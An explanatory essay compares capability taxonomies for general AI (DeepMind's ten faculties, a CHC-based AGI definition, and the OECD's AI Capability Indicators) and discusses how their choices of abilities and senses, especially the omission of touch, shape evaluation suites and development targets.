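# How capability taxonomies for general AI shape system design and evaluation suites

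## What a capability taxonomy is and what it is used for

A capability taxonomy is a structured list of the abilities that its authors expect a generally intelligent AI system to have. Most have two or more levels, with a few broad headings (perception, memory, reasoning) divided into narrower abilities. Researchers give much the same reason for writing the current lists: people have argued about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for years without a settled definition. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. Legg and Ben Goertzel then popularised the idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That wording leaves open which tasks and which people, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted in *Position* (2023). To write a taxonomy, researchers have to specify which tasks they mean. Developers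 can then use the list as a set of targets, and evaluators can use it as a plan for what to test.

### One branch from top to bottom

One example is a framework that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, which are the top-level entries in its list. The perception faculty includes visual perception, which is divided into abilities, narrower entries that a test can target. One of these is visual counting, the ability to determine how many objects or entities a visual scene contains.

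The branch so far contains no test of whether a system can count. One way to check is to show the system a picture and ask it to "Count the people in the picture". This is a sample question from the other list that matters here, the definition of AGI that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). A single question like this is called a test item. An evaluator learns very little from one item, since a system might guess correctly, or might count three people in a park but fail on thirty in a railway station, so a usable test of visual counting needs many items. An evaluation suite is a set of tests that evaluators assemble to cover a whole taxonomy or a stated part of it.

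Different taxonomies can also place the same test item under different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate entry for visual counting, and they list their question about the people in the picture as an example of visual processing in general. A system that gives the wrong number may have miscounted, failed to recognise a half-hidden figure as a person, or misread the request. Which ability the error counts against depends partly on which entries the taxonomy includes.

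Vision is also a modality, meaning a channel through which a system takes in information. Burnell and colleagues organise perception by modality. They give detailed entries for vision, hearing and text, but mention touch, smell and temperature without listing any abilities under them. A sense that a taxonomy omits, or names without listing any abilities for it, is an unspecified modality.

### Levels of AGI: grades without a list

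DeepMind's earlier framework, Levels of AGI, tried to measure progress without a list of capabilities. Morris and colleagues modeled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary for how much a vehicle drives itself. Levels of AGI grades AI systems on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

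On the performance scale, the first level above "no AI" is Emerging, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent, Expert and Exceptional begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman means outperforming everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so an evaluator would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults. Generality has two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, counted as narrow and Superhuman. ChatGPT and its competitors of September 2023 counted as general but only Emerging, because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but fell short of it at most other tasks.

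To classify a system as general, an evaluator has to know which tasks make up generality. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in that set, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as the metacognitive task of learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They suggested what a benchmark might include (language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and more) but did not propose one, because they thought the work was very complex and needed views from outside their own organisation and discipline. They held that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

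Later writers criticized the generality dimension in particular. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality by the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as binary, and they proposed five levels instead. Five levels better describe how general a system is, but evaluators still need a list of tasks to measure breadth against. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several ways of defining AGI, credits the DeepMind framework with making generality explicit but marks it down because it has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or choice of benchmarks.

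### The ten faculties in DeepMind's list

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues supplies the missing inventory. Three of its authors (Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) had also worked on Levels of AGI. Burnell and colleagues drew the framework's ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They call eight of these the basic building blocks of cognition. The other two are composites, made up of the eight working together in a particular setting.

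| Faculty | What it covers | Some of the entries beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing sensory information from the environment | Visual, auditory and text perception |
| Generation | Producing outputs such as speech, text, movements and computer actions | Speech generation, motor control, tool use |
| Attention | Focusing cognitive resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or task demands | Sustained attention, attention shifting |
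| Learning | Acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction | Concept formation, observational learning |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it over time | Semantic and episodic memory, forgetting |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and inferences by applying logical principles | Deductive, inductive and analogical reasoning |
| Metacognition | Knowing about one's own cognitive processes, and monitoring and controlling them | Confidence calibration, error monitoring |
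| Executive functions | Supporting goal-directed behaviour | Planning, inhibitory control, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains | Mathematical and commonsense problem solving |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Theory of mind, cooperation, deception |

Some placements may surprise readers. Working memory sits under executive functions because Burnell and colleagues regard it as combining memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Forgetting counts as an ability because a system that never discards outdated information will store and retrieve the rest less efficiently. The taxonomy lists deception and persuasion as social skills, with a note that either could be harmful depending on the context.

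Burnell and colleagues present their choice of these ten faculties as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They give theoretical reasons (for example, a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long tasks) but concede that empirical work has yet to connect each faculty to practical performance.

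They also specify what a system should be able to do and leave open how it does so. For this they cite David Marr, the vision scientist whose 1982 book separated what a visual system computes from how it computes it. In visual counting, a system earns the same credit whether it locates each person and keeps a tally or gets the number by a method nobody has identified. Levels of AGI had followed the same principle, so it did not require consciousness or human-like understanding. The principle also affects the entries in the 2026 list. For example, Burnell and colleagues do not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division describes mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share.

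### The ten domains adapted from CHC theory

Five months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had published a list with a different origin. They define AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult, and they divide that definition into ten equally weighted domains, their word for faculties. Three domains cover what a person learns through education: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The fourth, on-the-spot reasoning, is the ability to solve novel problems for which learned habits alone are not enough. The next three concern memory. Working memory holds and manipulates information in active attention, long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new things, and long-term memory retrieval is fluent and accurate access to what the system already knows, which includes not making things up. The last three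 are visual processing, auditory processing and speed at simple cognitive tasks.

The headings come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from test scores. A statistical technique called factor analysis groups tests on which the same people tend to do well, and researchers interpret each group as evidence of a shared underlying ability. A century of such analyses has produced a three-level hierarchy, which Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*. A general factor called *g* is at the top, followed by 17 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and auditory processing, and then more than 70 narrow ones, such as induction. Three of the 17, including tactile processing, remain unconfirmed, according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*. Niileksela and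 colleagues use the hierarchy to classify tests and do not take it to explain how people acquire skills.

The three theorists agreed less than the theory's single name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports that the test developer Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 to help the teams then building two intelligence tests communicate. John Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. John Carroll suspected that it reflected something biological, though he allowed that it might be a mathematical artefact. Hendrycks and colleagues can largely avoid this disagreement because they take their domains from the middle level of the hierarchy and add the domain scores to get a total.

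A more awkward objection is that the evidence for CHC theory is circular. Test developers used the theory, or its Cattell–Horn forerunner, to design the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests, then used data from those tests to confirm the theory. McGrew acknowledges the criticism for the early years but considers it moot today. Among other evidence, he cites an analysis of subtests from six batteries, with more than 3,900 participants, that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. He has a stake in the question, since he worked on the Woodcock–Johnson tests and later co-signed the Hendrycks definition. Still, the six-battery result answers much of the objection, at least for people. Human data cannot settle whether the scores of AI systems cluster in the same way.

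The ten domains correspond closely to ten of the 17 broad abilities, including the two that cover literacy and mathematics, and the other seven abilities have no domain. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or actuators. They do include sight and hearing, so they exclude only some senses.

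They also care more than Burnell and colleagues about how a system gets its results. They object to "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Their main example is a model that keeps an enormous amount of text in working memory because it cannot store anything for the long term. Such a model may seem to remember last week's conversation. An evaluator can record the difference if working memory and long-term storage are separate domains.

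### Describing a system, planning tests and setting targets

Burnell and colleagues hope their framework will be a practical roadmap. They also present it as a basis for building evaluations and a way to chart the strengths and weaknesses of existing systems. A taxonomy can work well for one of these uses and badly for another, and the consequences of leaving out an ability depend on the use.

Capability taxonomies can be used to describe what a particular system can do. Morris and colleagues suggested that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, should report the performance levels a system reaches on different kinds of task. If the taxonomy behind a card omits touch, the card contains no information about touch. This is a minor fault, and a sentence stating what the taxonomy doesn't cover would fix most of it. But a reader may mistake good scores in every listed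 category for a complete description. A fruit grower choosing a system to pick ripe peaches could see ten excellent scores and learn nothing about whether it can sense how hard it is squeezing.

Omissions matter more in a definition than in a looser description. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, so by their definition an AGI can lack any ability they leave out. They acknowledge that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive and that it excludes kinaesthetic abilities. Anyone who accepts the definition also accepts that exclusion, whether or not they have read the limitations section.

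A capability taxonomy can help organisations decide where to spend money and effort on new tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced DeepMind's framework together with a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, that offered $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations. The organisers compared existing tests with the faculties in the framework and limited the contest to the five where they judged the gap to be largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Each faculty had its own track with two awards of $10,000, and four grand prizes of $25,000 went to the best entries overall.

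The method can find missing tests only for abilities that the taxonomy lists. If visual counting had no test, an evaluator checking each entry would notice and could report it. DeepMind's taxonomy lists no abilities under touch, so the same evaluator would find no missing test to report. Perception was not among the five tracks, and Burnell and colleagues name it as an area where useful benchmarks already exist. That may be a fair judgement of sight but not apply to touch. When a taxonomy omits an ability, people lack evidence about it, and over time they can easily mistake the absence of bad results for a sign that there is no problem.

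A list can also serve as a development target. Hendrycks and colleagues match several of their entries to work already under way elsewhere: abstract reasoning to the ARC-AGI challenge, a set of puzzles for AI systems; the detection of physically implausible events in video to Meta's research on world models; memory for spatial layout to World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's start-up. The match does not show that a taxonomy steered any of these projects, which had their own reasons for existing. It does suggest how one could. A laboratory that wanted a higher total would look for its lowest entries and work on those, and would gain nothing from an ability that has no entry. (Some researchers object to the target itself, as the title of *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes plain.)

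Omissions are probably hardest to fix when developers have used the taxonomy as a target. An evaluator who notices that a description or test plan leaves out touch can add a line or commission a test. But if engineers have built a system without tactile sensors or tactile training data, a new test will only record a zero, and they will have to redesign the system to improve the score. Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy leaves some senses unspecified, and they advise both developers and evaluators to consider those senses. That advice is a short paragraph, though, and lists no ability for a developer to aim for.

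## Choosing which abilities to list

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from statistics on human test scores, and Burnell and colleagues took their faculties from a review of cognitive science. In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs international comparisons of skills, published a list that came instead from a group of experts, who wrote scales for policymakers. The choice of method matters because an ability can count as separate by one method's standard but not by another's.

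### Factor analysis with four tests

In this invented example, a researcher gives 500 adults tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation (deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles) and paper folding (predicting where holes punched in a folded sheet will appear when it is unfolded). For each pair of tests, the researcher computes a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

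| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Mental rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| General knowledge | 0.72 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Mental rotation | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Paper folding | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The question is how many underlying abilities, or factors, it takes to produce these correlations. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the factor influences its scores. If two tests share one factor and nothing else, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on that factor.

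A single factor cannot explain the whole table. If it did, the researcher could split the four tests into two pairs in any way, multiply the two correlations, and always get the product of all four loadings. Pairing vocabulary with general knowledge and mental rotation with paper folding gives 0.72 × 0.48, or about 0.35. Pairing vocabulary with mental rotation and general knowledge with paper folding gives 0.36 × 0.24, or about 0.09, which is only a quarter as large.

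Two factors fit. Let vocabulary and general knowledge load 0.9 and 0.8 on one of them, and let mental rotation and paper folding load 0.8 and 0.6 on the other. Then 0.9 × 0.8 gives the 0.72 in the table, and 0.8 × 0.6 gives the 0.48. When two tests load on different factors, the researcher also multiplies by the correlation between the factors, which here is 0.5. For vocabulary and mental rotation that gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the other three correlations come out right as well. (In a real study a computer searches for the loadings, and the fit is only approximate.)

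The researcher names the factors by looking at which tests load on each one, here calling one verbal and the other spatial. Since the two factors correlate at 0.5, the researcher can also repeat the analysis on the factors themselves and put a general factor above them. Each then loads about 0.71 on the general factor, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. With dozens of tests instead of four, this procedure yields the narrow abilities, broad abilities and *g* of CHC theory. But the researcher could also leave the 0.5 as a correlation between two abilities, and this model would fit the six correlations among the four tests just as well. This helps explain how Horn and Carroll could agree on broad abilities and disagree about *g*.

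The method's main attraction is that data can show that its users are wrong. A psychologist who believes that verbal and spatial ability are the same has to explain why a single factor doesn't fit the table. The method also has a practical benefit. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, publishers revised almost all the major clinical intelligence tests in the late 1990s and 2000s to follow CHC theory, openly or implicitly, so an evaluator who adopts the theory can use decades of tests aimed at its separate abilities.

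Still, the number of abilities is partly a matter of judgement. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a review for the OECD, Kyllonen counts about nine broad abilities, while the current version of CHC theory has 17. The choice of tests also limits which abilities an analysis can find. If the researcher had left out mental rotation and paper folding, no spatial factor could have emerged.

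### Abilities that almost everyone has

If a fifth test asks people to name 20 everyday objects from photographs and all 500 adults score 20 out of 20, its correlations with the other tests are undefined. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (how widely each is spread), and here both are zero. The test therefore has no loadings, and object recognition doesn't appear as a factor. If ten people lose a mark because they weren't paying attention, the correlations can be calculated, but they mostly reflect who was distracted.

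Factor analysis finds abilities on which people differ. An ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree may not appear in the results, even if it is essential to everything they do. This is rarely a problem when testing people, since employers and schools have no use for a test of something everyone can do. It is a problem when testing AI systems, which may lack abilities that people take for granted. The OECD observes that many skill taxonomies overlook these basic cognitive skills, which assessors rarely test in adults.

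A list based on CHC theory need not have the same gap. Hendrycks and colleagues include recognizing commonplace objects, and their sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Neither would do much to distinguish one well-educated adult from another. Both are sensible to test in a machine, but the reason for including them does not come from correlations among healthy adults.

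### Experiments, brain scans and patients

Cognitive scientists can identify an ability without relying on differences between healthy people. Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Dissociations, in which a patient loses one ability but keeps another, are an important kind of evidence. For example, people with visual agnosia can have trouble recognising objects while still seeing light, colour and edges. Burnell and colleagues cite research on agnosia as a reason to separate low-level from high-level visual perception. They list both edge detection and object recognition, even though most adults can do both.

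Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported in 1980 that people with amnesia could learn and retain a pattern-analysing skill. Burnell and colleagues cite this work for procedural memory (how to do things), which they list separately from semantic memory (facts) and episodic memory (particular events).

The disadvantage is that a literature review has no equivalent of the multiplication check above, which can show that two entries are really one. For instance, mathematical reasoning appears under reasoning, and mathematical problem solving appears under problem solving. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists often consider selective attention an executive function, and that a system's knowledge of its own limits could be a special case of world knowledge. They also acknowledge that learning and memory may be difficult to separate in a test, but they offer a rule that works in some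 cases. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has failed at learning, and one that takes in a fact and later loses it has failed at memory.

Overlap between faculties does little harm in a checklist, where at worst it produces a redundant test. It matters more when someone compares or adds up scores, because one weakness could lower several scores and look like several weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and say it is not a definitive account of cognition. That caution is warranted for the boundaries between faculties.

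### Expert scales for policymakers

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators consist of nine scales. Six concern mental and social abilities: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, manipulation (handling objects), and robotic intelligence (how well a robot copes with its surroundings and tasks). Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieval in Google Search, and a system at level 5 reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

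The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the scales measure abilities rather than tasks. Labour economists now usually break occupations into tasks, but a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow. Most tasks also need several abilities, and AI may be good at one and poor at another. For example, a nurse who lifts a patient while calming them uses both manipulation and social interaction.

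A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on the OECD's scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, at the end of a five-year process. The group used formal tests where it could find them, as in language and vision, which had decades of benchmarks. Social interaction and creativity lacked formal assessments, so the experts used their own judgement. This lets the OECD include abilities that matter at work but have no good test. The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which appears in the OECD technical report but not in the released set.

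Expert judgement also has problems, and the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges several. One is that its scales place the same weakness at different levels. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false information as fact. Systems overcome this only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, yet they can critically evaluate their own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. An official could reasonably conclude from the metacognition scale that a solution is near, and from the knowledge scale that it will be among the last advances to arrive.

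All nine ratings were at level 2 or 3, but a cluster in the middle was likely from the start because the experts had put past achievements at the lower levels and remaining problems at the upper ones. Each rating also describes the best technology in its area, so the nine together do not describe any one system. Creativity, for example, was at level 3 because of systems like AlphaZero, Google's board-game program, although the OECD considered language models typical level 2 systems.

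The OECD's indicators also describe AI as of November 2024, when GPT-4o was among the leading models, and are now badly out of date. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on a European Commission website, listed keeping the indicators current as one of the project's two priorities for that year. In June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, still listed no later edition.

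In May 2026, the project published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which applies the scales to occupations. It compares the abilities an occupation requires with the level AI has reached on each of the nine scales. A small gap means that AI is close to what the job requires. The gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that depend on contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. Some occupations were more exposed to robotics and machine vision than to language models. An analysis based on the ten CHC-derived domains would have missed many of these, since those domains leave out motor skills.

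### The three lists compared

The lists treat the senses differently, but they differ just as much on abilities that have little to do with perception.

| | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Outside the ten faculties, though they advise measuring it across all of them | One of ten domains, with ten entries and a tenth of the total | No scale of its own |
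| World knowledge | Part of memory, as semantic memory | One of ten domains | Shares a scale with learning and memory |
| Metacognition | One of ten faculties | No domain; avoiding hallucination, under memory retrieval, is the nearest entry | Shares a scale with critical thinking |
| Social cognition | A composite faculty that includes cooperation and negotiation | Theory of mind, one of five entries under reasoning | A scale for social interaction |
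| Physical manipulation | Motor control, a single entry under generation | Excluded, apart from moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse | Two scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence |

Intelligence tests mostly score a person's answers, not how sure the person was of them, which probably explains why the CHC-based list has no domain for metacognition. If two systems gave the same wrong dose for a medicine, one claiming 99% confidence and the other 55%, an evaluator who only checked for false answers would record the same error twice. An evaluator using DeepMind's taxonomy would also test confidence calibration, and the two systems could get very different results.

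All three lists include world knowledge, but the heading it falls under can change its importance. In the CHC-based definition, it counts for a tenth of the total. In DeepMind's taxonomy, it is one of five parts of memory, and Burnell and colleagues do not fix how much each part should count.

### Speed, creativity and propensities

DeepMind's list and the CHC-based list differ most directly on speed. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They also accept that speed is partly cognitive, because it depends on the strategy a system chooses and how well it connects a problem to what it knows. Their concern is that speed also depends on hardware and network connections. If a company moves a model to faster chips, the model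 will respond sooner even though its cognitive abilities haven't changed.

CHC theory includes speed because people vary in it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave speed 10% of the score in their AGI definition because they weighted every domain equally to prioritise breadth. They gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2025, three of the ten points for speed. A future system with the same speed score and full marks for everything else would total 93% and would not be AGI by their definition, even if a hardware upgrade could supply the missing points. Reporting speed next to each faculty, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem and still gives users the information.

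Researchers commonly define a creative output as both novel and of high quality. DeepMind's list of faculties leaves out creativity partly because people disagree about quality, especially when they have seen nothing like the output before. Burnell and colleagues add that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They instead test some components of creativity, such as cognitive flexibility, which includes producing a wide variety of ideas. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues include, under memory retrieval, the ability to think quickly of several solutions to a practical problem. Only the OECD gives creativity its own scale, which has to rely on expert judgement.

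Propensities are what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They include how willing it is to take risks and how far it acts on human values. Burnell and colleagues list the ability to mislead others as a social skill, but a system could have that ability and almost never use it. A high score for deception would show that the system can mislead people, but an evaluator would need other tests to find out how often it does. Burnell and colleagues leave those tests out of the taxonomy, though they consider them critical to decisions about deployment.

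### Is a human list the wrong reference for machines?

All three lists start from human abilities, so they can include abilities that a machine does not need and omit others that it has. Burnell and colleagues themselves think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI systems, and that these systems will have cognitive processes that people lack. AI systems already take in text directly, without seeing or touching it, and some perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light.

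Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two subtler errors in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). An evaluator may overlook an incidental feature of a test that makes a model fail even though it has the ability being tested. Or the evaluator may refuse to count a success because the model used a method people do not use. DeepMind's taxonomy largely avoids the second error because it rates systems on what they achieve, regardless of method. Hendrycks and colleagues are more open to this criticism because they want to know whether a system has the same narrow abilities as people, and they distrust "compensatory strategies".

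Marking a model down for not using the human method is fair in at least some cases. A model that keeps last week's conversation in a very large working memory will lose it when the space runs out, while a model with long-term storage will not. A test can reveal this difference without assuming that the human method is better. Where the two methods produce the same behaviour, marking the model down is much harder to justify.

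A broader reason to use humans as the reference is that people are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, the only existing example of general intelligence. The OECD adds that human abilities are relatively fixed, so a scale based on them will stay useful while AI changes quickly. This is only partly true, because people's abilities change as they adopt new tools, as José Hernández-Orallo points out in his work for the same OECD project. Many people now remember fewer facts because they can look them up, and most use a phone to find an unfamiliar address. But these changes are slow compared with AI development, and an evaluator can allow for them by testing a new sample of people.

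Some evidence suggests the human headings suit machines reasonably well. Stuart Elliott, who manages the project, matches learning, knowledge and reasoning in AI to three of Carroll's broad abilities. But this is weak evidence, because AI researchers borrowed much of their vocabulary from psychology.

How much the objection matters depends on the question. A list of human abilities is by definition the right one for testing whether a system can do what people can do, but it needs additions if the goal is to find out what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues have added a section on text perception, where they ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person reading it, and the OECD may extend its scales to abilities beyond the human range. Researchers can also look for factors in AI systems' scores without assuming that they will match those found in human scores.

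### Chollet's objection: skills are not intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a collection of skills, arguing that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but be unable to learn draughts.

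His formal measure takes into account three quantities: how far a task departs from what the system has met before (generalisation difficulty), the knowledge built into the system (priors), and the data it has since received (experience). In simplified form, each task that the system learns contributes

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure averages these contributions over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems with the same priors reach 90% on a new card game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. A test of skill gives them equal marks. On Chollet's measure the quick learner is far more intelligent.

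The objection applies most strongly to abilities that a system can acquire by training on text. In the CHC-based list, these are general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a combined 29 out of 30 points on these, but only 28 out of 70 on the other seven domains, including none for storing new long-term memories. The separate scores reveal the pattern Chollet warned about, which the total of 57% obscures. Reporting separate scores is a good reply to the objection, provided that the list includes learning and unfamiliar problems, as both this one and DeepMind's do. Burnell and colleagues also ask evaluators to keep test questions private, which makes it harder for a system to succeed by remembering answers.

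A learning test is only a partial reply, because it usually records whether a system learned something and not how much data it needed. Evaluators could fix this by reporting the number of examples or practice attempts next to each score. The rest of Chollet's formula would be harder to apply, because developers of large models rarely disclose all their training data. Without it, outsiders cannot say how much relevant experience a system had before the test began.

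Chollet's measure also requires a list, because someone has to choose the range of tasks to average over. He argued for using a human frame of reference to choose them. He also wanted tests to assume only a small set of priors that people share from early in life, such as basic ideas about objects and numbers. Efficiency is therefore better treated as a second thing to measure for each ability, alongside performance, than as a substitute for listing abilities. For many users, efficiency will matter less than performance. A hospital buying a system to read X-rays, for example, needs to know how accurate it is, however many images it took to train.

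## Deciding which senses to list and in how much detail

Under perception, Burnell and colleagues list 13 abilities for vision, 11 for hearing and four for text, but none for touch, smell or temperature. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch. Both groups had to decide which senses a general AI system should have and how finely to divide each one.

### Perception in DeepMind's taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues split each of the three modalities they describe in detail into low-level and high-level perception. Low-level perception picks out surface features, such as brightness or pitch, with little interpretation. High-level perception works out what the input means. They admit the line is fuzzy, because abilities range along a spectrum from detecting contrast to understanding a whole scene.

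| Modality | Low-level abilities | High-level abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (13) | Detecting light, contrast, colour, depth, motion and shape | Recognising, locating and counting objects; understanding images and video; picking out written words; reading comprehension |
| Hearing (11) | Detecting loudness, pitch and rhythm; separating and locating sounds; splitting speech into words | Understanding speech; identifying speakers; recognising sounds; understanding an auditory scene; listening comprehension |
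| Text (4) | Telling symbols apart; splitting characters into words | Understanding language; understanding code |
| Touch, smell, temperature (0) | None | None |

Language comprehension appears under all three detailed modalities because Burnell and colleagues place each aspect of language processing under the modality it arrives through. Evaluators can use this repetition to locate faults. If a system answers questions about a passage correctly when given the text but incorrectly when the passage is read aloud, the fault probably lies in its audio processing rather than its language comprehension.

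Burnell and colleagues cover the remaining senses in one paragraph. They think that each additional modality would probably give a system some useful information, and that touch, smell and temperature could all be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing. They leave the detail out of this first version because the relative importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour is unclear, though they advise developers and evaluators to consider them. The paragraph omits taste and proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are.

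Unclear importance is a weak reason for treating touch differently from hearing. Burnell and colleagues list rhythm perception under hearing, citing research on people but not arguing that intelligent behaviour depends on it. Their taxonomy also gives smell as an example of what a system's sensory memory should hold, which is odd because it lists no ability to smell.

Burnell and colleagues add in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, but they don't specify which ones it could do without, or how many. A system without a microphone would fail all 11 hearing abilities. It might still be intelligent according to the footnote, but according to their main hypothesis a serious weakness in perception would prevent it from doing some things most people can do. Both can be true, as they are of a deaf person. An evaluator who reports a perception score therefore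 has to explain whether it describes the system's intelligence or the range of tasks it can do.

### Why text counts as a modality

People take in text through another sense, usually sight, or touch if they read braille. A language model receives text as numbers, without the shapes of the letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The model then converts each number into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it can compute with.

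This means the model doesn't have to find words on a page, but it also hides information. If the software cuts "strawberry" into two fragments, the model receives two numbers instead of ten letters, and can spell the word only if it has learned during training which letters each fragment contains. Burnell and colleagues regard tokenisation and embedding as flawed and lossy, much like other forms of perception. They cite models' trouble with spelling and the errors that small changes to a text can cause.

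Hendrycks and colleagues test for the same weakness under a different heading. Their reading and writing domain includes one point for recognising letters and decoding words, with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". GPT-4 scored zero and GPT-5 got the full point. An evaluator using DeepMind's taxonomy could record GPT-4's failure under perception, whereas on the CHC-based list it falls under reading and writing.

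Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that text perception isn't a fundamental human ability and is in a sense an easier version of reading. They include it because text is central to modern society and to how current systems learn. Their list therefore includes abilities for a modality that people don't have, but none for touch. This is probably because the list follows the inputs of today's leading models, which take in text, images and sound. That makes the first version of the taxonomy easier to use, but also a less independent check on those models than a list based only on human cognition would be.

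### The cost of adding a sense

The perception faculty also includes multi-sensory integration, the ability to combine information from several modalities. People use it when they watch a speaker's lips to help follow the words in a noisy room. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure this ability for each combination of modalities, so the amount of testing depends heavily on how many modalities there are.

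Vision, hearing and text can form three pairs and one group of three, which makes four combinations. In general, a combination can either include or leave out each of *n* modalities, giving 2ⁿ possibilities. One of these is empty and *n* of them contain only a single modality. Taking those away leaves

2ⁿ − *n* − 1.

Adding touch, smell and temperature to the list would raise *n* to 6 and the number of combinations to 64 − 6 − 1 = 57.

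| Number of modalities | Pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 6 | 15 | 57 |

Adding detail within a sense requires far fewer new tests than adding a sense. A fourteenth visual ability would need one more test, but a sixth modality would add 31 combinations to test, in addition to its own abilities. If each combination needed 50 test items, the number of integration items would rise from 200 with three modalities to 2,850 with six. A human sample would also have to answer all of them, because Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with people on the same tasks.

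In practice evaluators could test far fewer combinations. Burnell and colleagues may have had only pairs in mind, and some pairs, such as text and smell, have few obvious uses. Text also complicates the comparison with people, because most people read by sight, so a test that combines text with an image tests only their vision. An evaluator with a limited budget might first add a test of vision and touch, which people use together when they pick something up, and test all six together only after someone has identified a purpose for doing so.

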